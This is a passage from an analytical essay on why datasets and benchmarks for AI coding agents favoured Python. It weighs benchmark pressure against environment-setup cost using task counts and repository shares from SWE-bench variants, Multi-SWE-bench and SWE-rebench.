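Companies competed on SWE-bench Verified, which contains only Python tasks. According to the ByteDance researchers, the best score rose from 0.4% to 65.4% in less than a year. A company trying to raise its score would want Python environments first, even if Go environments cost the same.

If this explanation is right, training sets should have begun to cover more languages soon after multilingual benchmarks appeared, whether or not setup had become easier. Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-bench's multilingual edition both came out in April 2025, and the training set Multi-SWE-RL was released with Multi-SWE-bench. Guo et al. and Wang et al. later used SWE-bench's multilingual edition to measure how much their own data improved a model.

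Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, on 5,016 records of agents working on SWE-smith's Python tasks, and the number of multilingual tasks it solved rose from 4 to 12 out of 300, or 4%. Guo and colleagues trained the same model on 3,872 records from MEnvData-SWE, and it solved 38% of the multilingual tasks. The two teams used different agents, so the mix of languages in the training data explains only part of the gap. Still, a company that tested only on Python would have missed most of this difference.

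Guo and colleagues' model also improved on SWE-bench Verified, a Python benchmark, from 7.5% to 54.6%, although only 16% of the tasks in MEnvData-SWE are in Python. Restricting a dataset to Python therefore probably helped Python scores less than builders may have assumed.

Copying and benchmark pressure would lead to nearly the same sets of languages, so it is hard to tell from public releases which one was responsible. Records of what AI companies ordered from environment builders would help. They would support the benchmark explanation if companies asked for Python even when builders offered Go at the same price, and the cost explanation if companies asked for Java and C++ but withdrew after seeing the price.

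### Before and after automated setup

Automated setup became common in 2025, so comparing language coverage before and after then gives a rough test. If the work of setting up environments had kept other languages out, coverage should have widened once automation reduced that work.

Language coverage did widen, but some of the timing doesn't fit the cost explanation. Two early automated systems, SetUpAgent in March 2025 and the first SWE-rebench two months later, worked only with Python. In between, people built the first broad benchmarks, the seven-language Multi-SWE-bench and the nine-language edition of SWE-bench, largely by hand.

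Automated pipelines covered more languages over time. SWE-Factory handled four in June 2025, SWE-Bench++ handled 11 in December, and SWE-rebench V2 handled 20 in 2026. RepoLaunch, the setup agent from the SWE-bench-Live project, now works with six of the languages in MEnvBench, including Go, Java and Rust. SWE-rebench V2 also has about 20 times as many tasks as the earlier Multi-SWE-bench.

Setup also became easier for Python. From the same 2,377 Python pull requests, Wang and colleagues' pipeline recovered about 2.4 times as many environments as SetUpAgent. Coverage of other languages may therefore have grown because builders could set up more environments in every language, even if other languages didn't become easier relative to Python.

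The number of tasks grew more for Go than for C and C++, which fits the cost explanation. Go went from 428 tasks in Multi-SWE-bench to about 6,600 in SWE-rebench V2, roughly a fifteenfold increase. C and C++ together went from 257 tasks to about 2,350 by the earlier estimate. That would be a ninefold increase, but the real number is probably lower.

Cost explains Java's coverage less well. Newer setup agents improved Java's success rate far more than that of C or C++, so falling costs should have helped Java most. Yet MEnvData-SWE has only 33 Java tasks, compared with 128 in Multi-SWE-bench. It also has fewer C++ tasks (31 compared with 129) but more Rust tasks (769 compared with 239). The low Java count could reflect a choice to attempt few Java tasks, since the number of attempts is unknown. Failed setups are a more likely cause of Java's low ranking in SWE-rebench V2.

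### Listed languages with few tasks or projects

A set can list a language without having enough tasks in it to be useful, or enough different projects. Multi-SWE-bench shows how much the second problem can vary:

| Language | Tasks | Repositories | Share from the largest repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 428 | 3 | 93% (GitHub's command-line tool) |
| JavaScript | 356 | 6 | 76% (Svelte) |
| Rust | 239 | 10 | 55% (clap) |
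| TypeScript | 224 | 3 | 78% (Material UI) |
| C++ | 129 | 5 | 43% (nlohmann/json) |
| Java | 128 | 9 | 33% (jackson-databind) |
| C | 128 | 3 | 64% (the Pony compiler) |

A language that is easy to build can still have narrow coverage. Go has the most tasks, but nearly all of them involve one program. Java has fewer than a third as many, spread over nine repositories, though half of the Java tasks come from three repositories in the Jackson family of libraries.

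The low counts for Java and C++ arose before human review. The annotators had only 156 Java tasks and 169 C++ tasks to rate, compared with 605 in Go, and they rejected a larger share of the Go tasks than of the Java or C++ tasks.

Setup effort also affects which projects represent a language. The ByteDance researchers accepted only repositories whose latest commit they could build and test with minimal manual work. All five of their C++ repositories are libraries that need few or no other libraries.

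The number of tasks needed depends on what they are for. SWE-bench's multilingual edition has 12 C++ tasks. If an agent solves six of them, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 25% to 75%. If it solved about half of 129 tasks, the range would be about 41% to 59%, though tasks from the same repository are weaker evidence about C++ in general than tasks from different ones.

For training, variety may matter more than the number of examples. Wang and colleagues added two small groups of SWE-Bench++ examples to the same Python training data and tested a smaller Qwen model on the 300 multilingual tasks. With 179 examples from 44 issues, the model solved seven tasks, compared with five before. With 145 examples from 145 issues, it solved 11. The four-task difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that a builder should add projects before collecting more attempts at the same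 issues.

By this standard, some rarely covered languages now have a reasonable start. Lua has the fewest candidates of the languages that Badertdinov and colleagues list, but at the average survival rate it would still have about 140 tasks in SWE-rebench V2, drawn from up to 243 repositories.
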